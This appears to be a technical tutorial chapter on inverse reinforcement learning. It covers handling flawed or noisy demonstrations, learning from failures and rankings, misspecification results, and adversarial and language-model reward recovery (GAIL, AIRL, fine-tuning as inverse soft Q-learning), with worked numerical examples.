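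Prior knowledge is a second source of information. The tolerance shrinks weights towards 0, which makes sense only if 0 is the best guess. Suppose an earlier maze gave the exit a weight of 4. Multiplying the baseline Q(τ) by the exponential of that earlier reward, and rescaling, gives a new baseline that reaches the exit 86% of the time. The fit then estimates only how the new demonstrations differ from this baseline. If nine of ten demonstrations reach the exit, the difference is within the tolerance and the weight stays at 4, compared with 2.25 when the fit starts from the original baseline.

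The drawback is that a wrong prior goes uncorrected when there is little data. In this example, the weight would stay at 4 even if the person reached the exit in only five of the ten recordings.

The third remedy is to choose which demonstrations to ask for. A demonstration adds little when the current model is already almost certain what the person will do. One attempt gives p(1 − p) information about the weight of a yes-or-no feature, where p is the model's probability that the feature occurs. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.001. One recording from a starting cell where the model gives the person an even chance of choosing the south wing therefore gives as much information as about 250 recordings from the usual start.

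To find such cases, the engineer can keep several rewards that fit the existing recordings about equally well, obtained by refitting on random subsets of the demonstrations or by moving along the flattest directions of H. The engineer then compares what these rewards predict for each available starting cell and layout, and asks for a demonstration where the predictions differ most. In the lobby, that means swapping the rooms. Each time the person then goes right, the odds that they like room A rather than like stepping left quadruple, so three such recordings raise the odds 64-fold. Recordings in the original layout don't change these odds.

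The sampled attempts used in the fit still have to match the starting cells and layouts of the chosen demonstrations. The safest approach is to compute the model's counts separately for each starting condition, using the same weights for all of them. The 1/n guarantee no longer applies directly, because each request depends on the earlier recordings, so the demonstrations are not independent draws from one distribution.

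## When demonstrations are noisy or flawed

Extra demonstrations reduce random errors, but they can't correct a mistake the demonstrator makes every time. The recordings usually contain some clue to what went wrong.

| Problem | How it shows in the recordings | Effect on the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recording noise | Jitter while the person stands still, impossible jumps | Averages out for some features, biases others |
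| Random slips | Mistakes in different places each time | Usually weakens the weights |
| Consistent bad habit | The same quirk in nearly every attempt | Gives the habit its own weight |
| Failed attempts | Outcomes fall into two separate groups | Lowers the weight on success |
| Disagreement | Each person is consistent, but people differ | Opposite preferences cancel out |

Relative-entropy IRL handles all five the same way. It doesn't assume the expert is optimal, but it matches the average of whatever the recordings contain.

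### What the average keeps and loses

Recording noise matters most for features that aren't linear in the measurements. Suppose a motion-capture system records 120 frames a second and each position has a random error of about 1 mm. The errors in position average out. But velocity is calculated from the difference between two positions, so its error is about 0.17 m/s. This makes the average squared velocity about 0.03 m²/s² too high. Boularias and colleagues used squared velocities as features in ball-in-a-cup, and they filtered the recordings first to make them consistent with their simulator. One could also add the same noise to the sampled trajectories, so that the feature averages of the demonstrations and the samples have the same bias.

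Random slips are often harmless. If they reduce the person's success rate in the exit example from 90% to 70%, the odds of success fall from 9:1 to 7:3, and exact matching lowers the exit's weight from 4.39 to 3.04. The weight stays positive as long as the person succeeds more often than the baseline's 10%. An agent that maximises this reward will still try to reach the exit every time, so it doesn't copy the slips.

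But slips can also reverse the sign of a weight. In the earlier example, touching a wall got a positive weight because the person did it more often than the baseline, but they may dislike walls and have hit them only because they were moving fast. Adding a feature for speed might fix this, because the fit could then attribute the collisions to the person's hurry.

A consistent habit is harder to deal with. If walking close to the wall makes no difference to reaching the exit, but the person does it in 80% of attempts and the baseline does it in 20%, it gets a weight of ln 16 ≈ 2.77. The weight would be the same whether the person likes walls, feels safer near them or has never thought about it.

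When demonstrations come from several people, their average may not match anyone's behavior. If one person takes the north corridor 90% of the time and another takes it 10% of the time, the average is 50%. If the baseline is also 50%, the pooled weight is 0, although fitting each person separately gives +2.20 and −2.20. Comparing the separate fits before pooling the recordings is an easy way to detect this.

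### Table tennis players of different skill

Muelling and colleagues used flawed play as a point of comparison. They recorded five beginners and three club players. One club player was the opponent in every game, and the other seven people each played him three times: once cooperatively, once competitively while he returned the ball cooperatively, and once with both trying to win. The rackets had surfaces that prevented spin because the cameras couldn't measure it well.

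Only one player beat the opponent in the fully competitive game, winning 41 of 75 rallies. His rallies from that game became the expert demonstrations. The non-expert data came from the other players' games, including the second club player's, and from the expert's own cooperative game.

The table shows how far each left-out player's average reward fell below the expert's under the relative-entropy reward, without the feature for winning and losing.

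| Player | Points won and lost in the competitive game | Reward below the expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner 1 | 13–33 | 0.70 |
| Beginner 2 | 17–33 | 0.11 |
| Beginner 3 | 10–33 | 0.60 |
| Beginner 4 | 5–33 | 0.80 |
| Beginner 5 | 17–33 | 0.42 |
| Club player | 20–33 | 0.31 |

Players who won more points generally had smaller gaps (the correlation is about −0.83, though with only six players). Beginner 2 is an exception. Muelling and colleagues suggest that this player either chose shots much as the expert did but lacked the practice to execute them, or differed from the expert in ways the features missed. The club player executed shots well but chose them less effectively. An engineer deciding whether a demonstration is useful needs to know whether its flaws come from bad choices or bad execution.

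The expert scored 0.55 lower in his cooperative game than in his competitive play, and lower than two of the beginners, because he was trying to keep the rally going. A recording can therefore look flawed because the person was pursuing another goal.

The expert's most distinctive choices were hitting diagonally to the opponent's backhand and placing the ball far to the side of the opponent's racket. Both differences were statistically significant. Their timing suggests that the expert planned to force the opponent into the backhand corner, then use the next shot to put the ball out of reach. In the relative-entropy fit, the advantage from sideways distance was about 0.08 on average but 0.40 on the last shot of a rally.

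Muelling and colleagues also list playing the ball flat as a key element of the strategy, but their test doesn't support this (p = 0.73 for the relative-entropy reward). Two max-margin methods based on Abbeel and Ng's work also separated the expert from the others, so the study supports IRL in general more than relative entropy in particular. Because the study had one expert and one opponent, it can't show whether hitting to the backhand is good strategy, the expert's habit, or a response to this opponent's weakness.

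### Learning from failed attempts

Many engineers discard failed demonstrations. For example, Boularias and colleagues gave their method only successful ball-in-a-cup movements. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) argues that failures are useful and sometimes easier to obtain, since even a non-expert can crash a simulated robot in several ways.

Their method extends maximum causal entropy IRL. Each feature has two weights, one from the successes and one from the failures, and the reward uses their sum. The algorithm repeats these steps:

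1. Compute the policy for the current reward.
2. Move each success weight a small step towards matching the feature's count in the successful demonstrations.
3. Set each failure weight to (policy's count − count in the failures)/λ.
4. Reduce λ, until it reaches a chosen minimum.

If the failed demonstrations hit an obstacle more often than the policy does, the obstacle gets a negative failure weight, which pushes the policy further away from it. The algorithm starts with a large λ so that the failures have little influence at first, because the weights can otherwise oscillate.

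Failures have less influence on the final reward than these steps suggest. Suppose successful attempts turn left 90% of the time, failed ones turn left 10% of the time, and a policy with no reward would turn left half the time. With λ = 1, the failure weight settles at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 and the success weight at 1.40. Their sum is 2.20, the same weight ordinary IRL gives without the failures. The policy must still match the successes, so when the successes are enough to determine the sum of the two weights, the failures don't change it.

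Failed attempts can still help where the successful ones leave the reward undetermined, for example in parts of the environment that successful attempts can't reach. They can also speed up the fit. If no successful attempt hits an obstacle, the obstacle's reward weight should fall without limit, and the failed attempts push it down sooner.

Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. They used three sets of failures. In the first, the robot sought out the obstacle. In the second, it sought out both the obstacle and the target, so the failures partly resembled the successes. In the third, the failures showed collisions, while the successes showed only how to reach the target. Averaged over 20 runs, the method outperformed ordinary IRL on all three sets after 60 iterations.

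The advantage in the first case persisted even with successful demonstrations from 2,000 starting states. That many starts should determine nearly everything about the reward, so ordinary IRL had probably not converged after 60 iterations. Some of the reported benefit may therefore come from faster fitting.

Shiarlis and colleagues also used data from a real robot that approached people. An expert steered it politely 47 times, and the failures were 59 simulated drives that deliberately broke social norms, for example by running into people. Nobody knew the true reward for polite driving, so they used IRL to fit one reward to each set of recordings and treated these as the true rewards. The new method again did better, but this tests whether it can recover a reward that IRL produced, not whether people would find the robot polite.

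Later methods differ in how they use failed demonstrations. Xie, Li and Zhang, in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn failures into constraints on the possible rewards. *TW-CRL* (2025) criticises the 2016 method for not fully analysing patterns of failure, and adds information about time. That makes sense because an attempt that ends badly may have gone well for most of its length, and a feature count over the whole attempt penalises every step equally.

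### Ranking attempts instead of matching them

Often nobody can produce a good demonstration, but people can say which of two poor ones is better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used such rankings in a method called T-REX. It looks for a reward R that makes the preferred attempt likely to have the higher total:

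P(attempt j is better than attempt i) = exp R(τⱼ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ))

Suppose three attempts bump into walls six, four and two times, and someone ranks them in that order from worst to best. If the baseline averages four bumps, the same as the demonstrations, relative-entropy IRL gives bumps a weight of 0. T-REX gives them a negative weight, because attempts with fewer bumps ranked higher. With a weight of −1, the model gives the attempt with two bumps an 88% chance of being better than the one with four. Training an agent on this reward pushes it toward zero bumps, which none of the demonstrations achieved.

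In the 2019 experiments, this kind of extrapolation often let T-REX agents score more than twice as much as the best demonstration on several Atari games and simulated robot tasks. But the method also extrapolates from coincidences. If the better demonstrations happened to cross more red tiles, the learned reward may lead the agent to seek out red tiles.

D-REX, a follow-up by the same group, produces the ranking automatically. It clones the demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of random action and assumes that noisier attempts are worse. That assumption is reasonable when the demonstrator is clearly better than chance. It doesn't help with bad habits, though, because adding random actions also makes the habit less frequent, so the attempts with the most wall-hugging would rank highest.

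Rankings can also mislead when they leave out an important comparison. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give an example with a best, a middling and a worst action. Two middling demonstrators and one good demonstrator are each ranked above the worst one, but the good demonstrator is never compared with the middling ones. The fitted reward then goes entirely to the middling action. Adding one comparison between the good demonstrator and a middling one fixes this example. Kim and colleagues also point out that rankings don't suit demonstrators who are equally good overall but specialise in different things.

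### Weighting demonstrators by confidence

Recordings from more reliable demonstrators can count for more. Suppose ten recordings come from someone who reaches the exit 90% of the time and ten from someone who reaches it 50% of the time. The plain average is 70%, with a weight of 3.04. Giving the weaker demonstrator's recordings a quarter of the influence raises the average to 82% and the weight to 3.71. It also reduces the effective sample size from 20 recordings to about 15, so the tolerance should be slightly larger.

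When nobody knows whom to trust, the fit can estimate it. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, took this approach. One common way to do it is to assume that all demonstrators share a reward but follow it with different degrees of consistency:

Pₖ(τ) ∝ Q(τ) exp(βₖ θ·f(τ))

Here βₖ is larger for a more consistent demonstrator. In the exit example, βθ is 4.39 for the better demonstrator and 2.20 for the weaker one. Setting the better demonstrator's β to 1 gives the exit its full weight of 4.39 and the weaker demonstrator a β of 0.5, so the weaker recordings no longer dilute the reward.

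A single β per demonstrator can account for random slips, which weaken all of a person's preferences by roughly the same factor, but not for habits. If the weaker demonstrator also stays closer to walls than the better one, no single β can explain both the lower success rate and the stronger preference for walls.

Estimating reliability from agreement also works poorly when the same mistake is common, because the person who avoids it looks like the outlier. Brown and colleagues note that some earlier methods can identify a few bad demonstrations without labels, but only if most demonstrations come from experts.

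### Setting a limit on how bad each demonstrator is

Kim and colleagues avoid modelling the mistakes. For each demonstrator k, the engineer declares a limit εₖ on how much return that person loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The method keeps every reward that satisfies

(highest achievable return under r) − (demonstrator k's return under r) ≤ εₖ

for all the demonstrators. Rewards in the basic version are non-negative and add up to 1 over all states and actions, so that the limits have a fixed scale. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining rewards.

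Suppose left is the better choice at a junction. One good demonstrator goes left 99% of the time, with a declared limit of 0.01 on the average reward lost by choosing badly. Nine poor demonstrators always go right, with limits of 1. Pooled, they go left 9.9% of the time, so relative-entropy IRL with a 50% baseline gives left a weight of −2.21, which wrongly favors right. Under Kim and colleagues' method, if right were better by g, the good demonstrator would lose 0.99g on average, so g can be at most about 0.01, while left can be better by up to 1. The poor demonstrators don't rule out anything, however many there are.

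The method still has to choose one reward from the set. Kim and colleagues choose the one that gives the average demonstrator the largest advantage over a baseline policy, which they assume is substantially worse than the demonstrators. That assumption fails at this junction because the baseline, a coin toss, goes left more often than the average demonstrator. The rule would therefore choose the reward that makes right better by 0.01, and an agent trained on it would always go right. Giving the good demonstrator most of the weight in the average would avoid this.

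Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about the set, provided that the declared limits don't exclude the true reward. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The second needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but every seriously wrong reward must break at least one demonstrator's limit. That demonstrator's declared limit must also be close to their actual loss, so the engineer needs to know fairly accurately how badly they perform.

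They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew only one portal, different from everyone else's, and took the ordinary route past the rest. The table shows how much the truly optimal behaviour lost under the recovered reward, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
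|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Averaging fails in the second test because 19 of the 20 demonstrators walk past any given portal. A method that matches frequencies therefore treats using that portal as unusual behaviour.

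Two features of the test make the comparison less convincing. A reward that is the same everywhere would score a perfect 0 on this measure, although it is useless for training. Maximum entropy also had to use rewards that sum to 1 over 2,000 state-action pairs, with β fixed at 1, which probably kept it from fitting demonstrators who rarely acted at random. A second experiment avoids the first problem. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a language model learned to judge their answers. With all five demonstrators, it preferred the optimal answer to a nearly optimal one 75% of the time. A constant reward would score 50%, and the maximum-entropy version averaged 32%.

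Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are often unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data. But this requires an independent measure of performance, which may be missing in the tasks where people use IRL.

### Why behaviour can't separate preferences from irrationality

All these remedies add information that the recordings don't contain, such as labels, rankings or limits. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann argued that some such addition is unavoidable. They describe behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward and a planner (the process that turns the reward into actions), and the recordings show only the behaviour.

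The wall-hugging person could be any of the following:

- someone who likes walls and acts rationally
- someone who dislikes walls and always does the opposite of what they want
- someone with no preferences who follows a fixed routine

All three predict the same actions. The formula with βₖ has the same ambiguity, since reversing the signs of both β and θ leaves their product unchanged. Recording the person in other mazes doesn't distinguish the three, because the routine can specify what the person does in each maze.

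Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A program that produces the person's behaviour needs only a short addition to turn it into any of the three explanations above, so all three are almost as simple as the simplest possible explanation. The true explanation may well be more complicated, because it has to describe the person's actual biases.

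People can still infer preferences despite this result, and they do so all the time by assuming that others mostly try to get what they want and make familiar kinds of mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't confirm these assumptions.

An engineer can often make such an assumption explicit and easy to use. For instance, they can tell the person that only reaching the exit counts, pay them for reaching it, and record a few more attempts. If the person still stays close to the wall, it's probably a habit, and the engineer can leave wall distance out of the reward. This assumes the person understood the instruction and cares about the payment, which is easier to defend than assuming they never make mistakes.

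### How wrong the assumed model can be

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate studied when IRL can still recover a usable reward if the assumed planner is wrong. Their answer depends on the model and on what "usable" means.

A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-term value. Skalse and Abate proved that, even if the exact probabilities are wrong, this model recovers a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the demonstrator's most likely action in every state is an optimal one. Demonstrators who slip at random usually meet this condition, since someone who goes the right way only 60% of the time is still most likely to go the right way. A habit violates it in any state where the habitual action isn't optimal.

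Recovering the correct order of all policies, from best to worst, is much harder. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models can still do this with a wrong estimate of how consistent the demonstrator is, but they tolerate little other error. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator tolerates no error.

In general, none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition function. Potential-based shaping does not change behaviour, so demonstrations cannot reveal whether the recovered reward includes it. Suppose the fit assumes γ = 0.99 and includes a shaping term with a potential of 10 in one room. Staying in the room then changes the reward by 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 per step. If the true discount factor is 0.9, the change would have to be −1 to leave the optimal policy unchanged. The recovered reward therefore contains a hidden bonus of 0.9 for every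 step spent in that room.

These theorems establish whether an error is possible but not how large it is. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate characterised how far behaviour can depart from the model before the error in the reward exceeds a chosen threshold. They concluded that even mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

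For example, with a 50% baseline, going left gets a weight of 4.60 if the demonstrator does it 99% of the time and 6.91 if they do it 99.9% of the time. A slightly careless demonstrator could easily produce this difference of less than one percentage point, yet the larger weight is about one and a half times the smaller. Left still ranks above right in both cases, but the trade-off against other features changes.

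Kim and colleagues' method partly addresses this concern because it doesn't assume any planner. It still assumes that each person's loss is below a declared limit, which is the kind of outside assumption Armstrong and Mindermann showed is necessary. The theorems also concern ideal data, so small samples add further error.

### How far a true environment reward limits the damage

If the potential is fixed and equals 0 at the end of each attempt, shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, no matter how flawed the recovered reward is. The agent can therefore eventually unlearn the demonstrator's mistakes.

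How long the agent takes to recover from flawed demonstrations depends on the flaw. If slips shrink all the weights by the same factor, they only weaken the hint, and multiplying the potential by a constant repairs it. A demonstrator's habit gives the agent wrong starting estimates, which it must correct through experience. With a learning rate of 0.1, and assuming the estimates for later states are already right, an error of 5 falls below 0.1 after 38 visits. An error of 50 takes 59 visits, so a much larger error in one state needn't take much longer to correct.

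Errors in the potential do more harm when they make the agent avoid good states than when they attract it to bad ones. An agent drawn to the wrong corridor goes there and discovers the mistake, but an agent steered away from the right corridor may rarely visit it and therefore rarely correct the estimate. Enough random exploration solves this in theory, as it does for PIES, but a short training run may end before that happens.

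A true environment reward also doesn't protect the agent or its surroundings during training. In the maze experiment by Suay and colleagues, the agent still hit walls early on.

Methods that learn from failures can also shape the reward in a sparse-reward task. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, train a classifier to measure how much the agent's behaviour differs from past failures, use the result as a dense reward, and report results competitive with existing methods. An agent can differ from past failures without succeeding, so an engineer who adds such a reward directly should check that the agent can't collect it by doing something new and pointless. Using the classifier's measure as a fixed potential instead would restore the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

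The guarantee assumes that the environment reward is complete. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a person and no other reward, and polite demonstrations produce a recovered reward that penalises cutting in front of people. Using that recovered reward as a potential may make the robot polite early in training. But if cutting in front is the quickest route, it is still the optimal policy, and a well-trained robot will do it. Potential-based shaping removes the demonstrator's good preferences along with the bad habits, unless the environment reward includes those preferences. An engineer who wants the robot to stay polite has to add politeness to the environment reward, and then has to be much more confident that its recovered weight is right.

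## Neural-network rewards and language models

A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, so it can account for politeness only if some feature measures it. If the features are the pixel brightnesses from a robot's camera, no weighted sum of them reliably indicates whether the robot is cutting in front of someone, because the person may appear anywhere in the image. A neural network can compute its own features from such inputs, so it is the natural replacement for a linear reward when nobody can specify the features by hand.

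With a fixed sampling policy, long tasks already need far too many sampled trajectories, and a neural-network reward makes this worse. A linear reward links unvisited states to visited ones through shared features, whereas a network can assign a huge reward to any state that appears in the demonstrations but not in the samples. The samples therefore have to resemble the demonstrations much more closely than they would with a linear reward.

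### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, kept the importance sampling of relative-entropy IRL but retrained the sampling policy throughout the fit. They use a cost c, which is the reward with its sign reversed, and a neural network computes it. The network minimises

L = (1/N) Σ c(τ) + ln[(1/M) Σ exp(−c(τ))/q(τ)]

The first sum runs over the N demonstrations and the second over M sampled trajectories, where q(τ) is the probability of sampling τ. The first term lowers the cost of the demonstrations. The second estimates ln Z and raises the cost of sampled trajectories that currently have a low cost. With a linear cost, L is the negative of the dual function of relative-entropy IRL with a uniform reference distribution and no tolerance.

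The best sampling distribution for estimating Z is proportional to exp(−c(τ)), and a policy trained on the current cost with an entropy bonus approaches it. So the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and add the new trajectories to the earlier ones.
2. Update the cost network using the demonstrations and all the samples.
3. Improve the policy slightly under the new cost, with a limit on its relative entropy from the old policy.

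In the exit example, 100 random attempts were about as useful as 12 equally weighted ones. If the sampling policy reached the exit 90% of the time, as the demonstrator did, all 100 attempts would have equal weight.

Retraining the sampler doesn't fully solve the problem of missing samples. Finn and colleagues found that, with small batches, the loss often fell without limit, much as the exit's weight grew without limit when no sample reached the exit. They fixed this by adding the demonstrations to the samples, so that lowering a demonstration's cost also increases the second term of the loss. Adding them requires the probability of sampling each demonstration, which is unknown, so they estimated it by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the demonstrations.

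They also added two penalties to the network's training. One discourages abrupt changes in the cost over time. They say the other makes the cost fall steadily along each demonstration, but the printed formula penalises the cost only when it rises by more than 1 in a step, so the formula probably has a sign error. A steadily falling cost would be more like a potential than an ordinary recovered reward is.

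Finn and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm, with 25 to 30 demonstrations per task that people recorded by moving the arm. A cost function they wrote by hand for putting a plate in a dish rack had produced an aggressive movement that cracked a plate. They compared the method with relative-entropy IRL, which used the same kind of network and penalties.

| Task | Relative-entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: its own policy | New policy trained on the learned cost |
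|---|---|---|---|
| Put a plate in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pour almonds into a cup | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

Guided cost learning and relative-entropy IRL used similar numbers of samples to fit the cost (90 and 100 on the plate task), so the difference in their results came from the retrained sampler. The network also mattered, because neither method ever poured successfully with a simpler cost that had no hidden layers.

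The last column matters most to anyone who wants to reuse a reward. Finn and colleagues explain that the learned cost is accurate only near the trajectories they sampled, and that on hard tasks one can keep the policy and discard the cost. This is reasonable for teaching a robot to pour almonds, but it leaves no reward for shaping another agent. They also tried to learn a cost directly from pixels and failed because too many costs fitted the data. For pouring, they instead used visual features from a separately trained network.

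### Replacing the weights with a classifier

Ho and Ermon proposed generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the agent's, and rewards the agent for steps that the classifier mistakes for the demonstrator's. If D(s, a) is the probability the classifier gives to the demonstrator, the objective is

min over π, max over D: E_demo[ln D(s, a)] + E_π[ln(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

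where H(π) is the policy's causal entropy and λ sets its importance. The agent's reward for a step is −ln(1 − D). A step that is nine times as common in the demonstrations as in the agent's attempts gets D = 0.9 and a reward of 2.30. A step that is equally common in both gets D = 0.5 and a reward of 0.69.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives an equivalent objective: minimise the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of visits, minus the entropy term. This divergence is a symmetric variant of relative entropy. GAIL therefore matches how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, rather than the counts of a few hand-chosen features.

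*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out, however, that once the agent matches the demonstrator, the classifier outputs 1/2 everywhere and gives no information about what the demonstrator wanted. Osa and colleagues don't count GAIL as fully IRL for this reason. A new agent trained on the frozen final classifier would receive a constant reward of 0.69 per step, which favours never leaving the maze.

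GAIL also needs many attempts. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes the usual training as on-policy, meaning that each policy update uses fresh attempts by the current policy. The paper aims to reduce sample inefficiency and reward bias in adversarial imitation.

### How AIRL separates the reward from the potential

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine developed to recover reusable rewards, changes the form of the classifier:

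D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g and h are neural networks, and the agent's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals f − ln π(a|s). When the agent matches the demonstrator, the classifier still outputs 1/2, but f equals ln π(a|s) and so retains information about the demonstrator's choices.

The last two terms of f have the form of a shaping reward with potential h. They can absorb the shaping that demonstrations can't rule out, which leaves g as the estimate of the reward itself. In the lobby from earlier, the person goes left to room A 80% of the time, and this fits either a liking for room A or a liking for stepping left. Matching the choice of door requires

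0.9 × (h(A) − h(B)) = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

so h(A) is 1.54 higher than h(B). The person behaves the same way in both rooms, so g − h must also be the same in both, and g(A) is 1.54 higher than g(B). AIRL has settled on a liking for room A. It did so only because g can't depend on the action, so if the person really likes stepping left, the answer is wrong. The formal guarantee requires deterministic outcomes, enough connections between states and a true reward that depends only on the state.

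The network h, which AIRL separates out and discards, may be more useful for shaping than g. When the fit is exact, h equals the value function of the recovered reward, including the entropy bonus, plus a constant. In a maze where g is high only at the exit, h rises along the whole route, so it could guide an agent where g could not. An engineer would still have to freeze h and set it to 0 at the end of each attempt.

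| Method | What it trains | New attempts | Typical way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-entropy IRL | Weights on chosen features | One batch can be enough | A few samples dominate, or none succeed |
| Guided cost learning | Cost network and sampling policy | Some for every policy update | The cost is wrong away from the samples |
| GAIL | Classifier and policy | Many for every policy update | Training is unstable, or the reward ends up flat |
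| AIRL | Reward, potential and policy | Many for every policy update | Training is unstable, or the true reward depends on actions |

The instability in the last two rows occurs because each network's target depends on the other. If the classifier trains too slowly, the agent collects reward for exploiting the classifier's mistakes. If it trains too quickly, it separates the demonstrations from the agent's attempts perfectly by some irrelevant detail, and its output no longer distinguishes good attempts from bad ones.

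### The reward inside a fine-tuned language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so transitions are deterministic, and the relative-entropy solution can't change the probabilities of chance outcomes as it did in the gamble.

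Let the baseline be a reference model π_ref. For a prompt x and a response y, the relative-entropy solution is

P(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = ln[P(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + ln Z(x)

If training on demonstrations has produced the model P, the reward of a response is its log-probability under P minus its log-probability under the reference model, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Both log-probabilities can be computed directly from the models, so there is no need to fit a separate reward model. The constant is unknown, but it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. It doesn't cancel across prompts, so the difference in log-probabilities alone can't show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another.

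Suppose the reference model gives the good answer to a question 20% of the time and the trained model gives it 50% of the time. The log ratio is ln 2.5 = 0.92 for the good answer and ln 0.625 = −0.47 for the rest, a difference of 1.39.

The identity holds for any two models that can produce the same responses, so it is not evidence that the reward is good. For example, if training has taught the model to copy typing errors, the log ratio rewards them.

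Using the log ratio between a trained model and its reference as the reward also limits what further training can achieve. Suppose an engineer trains a new model on this reward while penalising its relative entropy from the reference. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy is the model that supplied the reward, so there is no improvement. Halving the penalty raises the probability of the good answer from 50% to 80%. This gain comes from extrapolating beyond the demonstrations, which also magnifies accidental increases in probability. A strange response whose probability has risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 has a log ratio of 4.6, five times that of the good answer, and with no penalty the best policy would choose it instead.

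### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse soft Q-learning

Inverse soft Q-learning, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids training two opposing networks. It learns a single function Q(s, a), from which the policy and reward both follow. As in causal-entropy IRL, V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over actions. With no discounting and deterministic transitions,

ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

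r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, applied this to supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train a language model on demonstrations, which raises the probability of each token the expert wrote. Without an extra penalty on the reward, inverse soft Q-learning maximises the demonstrations' average of

Σₜ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀)

Replacing each Q with ln π + V makes the V terms telescope, leaving only Σₜ ln π(aₜ|sₜ), which is exactly what fine-tuning maximises. This result is less surprising given the earlier equivalence between maximum entropy and maximum likelihood, but it makes the reward available at every token.

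The two equations above also give ln π(a|s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s). The fine-tuned model's log-probability is therefore the reward plus a potential-based shaping term. Li and colleagues conclude that this log-probability can be used directly as a dense reward.

But a log-probability is never positive, so each extra token lowers the total. Ten tokens with a probability of 80% each add up to −2.2, while 100 tokens with 90% each add up to −10.5. An agent trained on this reward would learn to stop early. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a reference model:

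r̂(s, a) = ln π_SFT(a|s) − ln π_ref(a|s)

π_SFT is the fine-tuned model. The reference π_ref is not the original model but a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning, so r̂ rewards only what changed in the second half. In their tests, the halfway checkpoint worked best. They explain that an earlier one makes the rewards large and noisy, while a later one is so close to the final model that little signal remains.

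The subtraction can introduce a length bias in the opposite direction to the one it is claimed to cancel. On text sampled from the fine-tuned model, the expected value of r̂ at each token is a relative entropy, which is never negative. Longer responses will therefore tend to receive more reward at the start of training.

### Results on four models

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 prompts with demonstrated responses. They then trained each fine-tuned model on the same prompts by reinforcement learning with r̂. On three benchmarks, GPT-4o compared the resulting model's responses with those of the fine-tuned model, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. A fourth benchmark, MT-Bench, scores conversations from 1 to 10.

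| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | MT-Bench, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 5.74 → 6.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 6.83 → 7.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 5.23 → 5.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 5.32 → 5.54 |

The method outperformed plain fine-tuning in all 16 comparisons, and SPIN and GSIL, two other methods that learn only from demonstrations, in all but one. Without the reference model, win rates fell to between 40% and 51%, so using the raw log-probability usually made the model worse.

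Giving the whole reward at the end of the response, instead of token by token, worked nearly as well on Gemma but failed on Mistral, with win rates of 47% to 50%. Token-level rewards seem to help, but how much depends on the model. The results have no error bars, and if GPT-4o tends to favour longer answers, the bias in r̂ could explain part of the gain.

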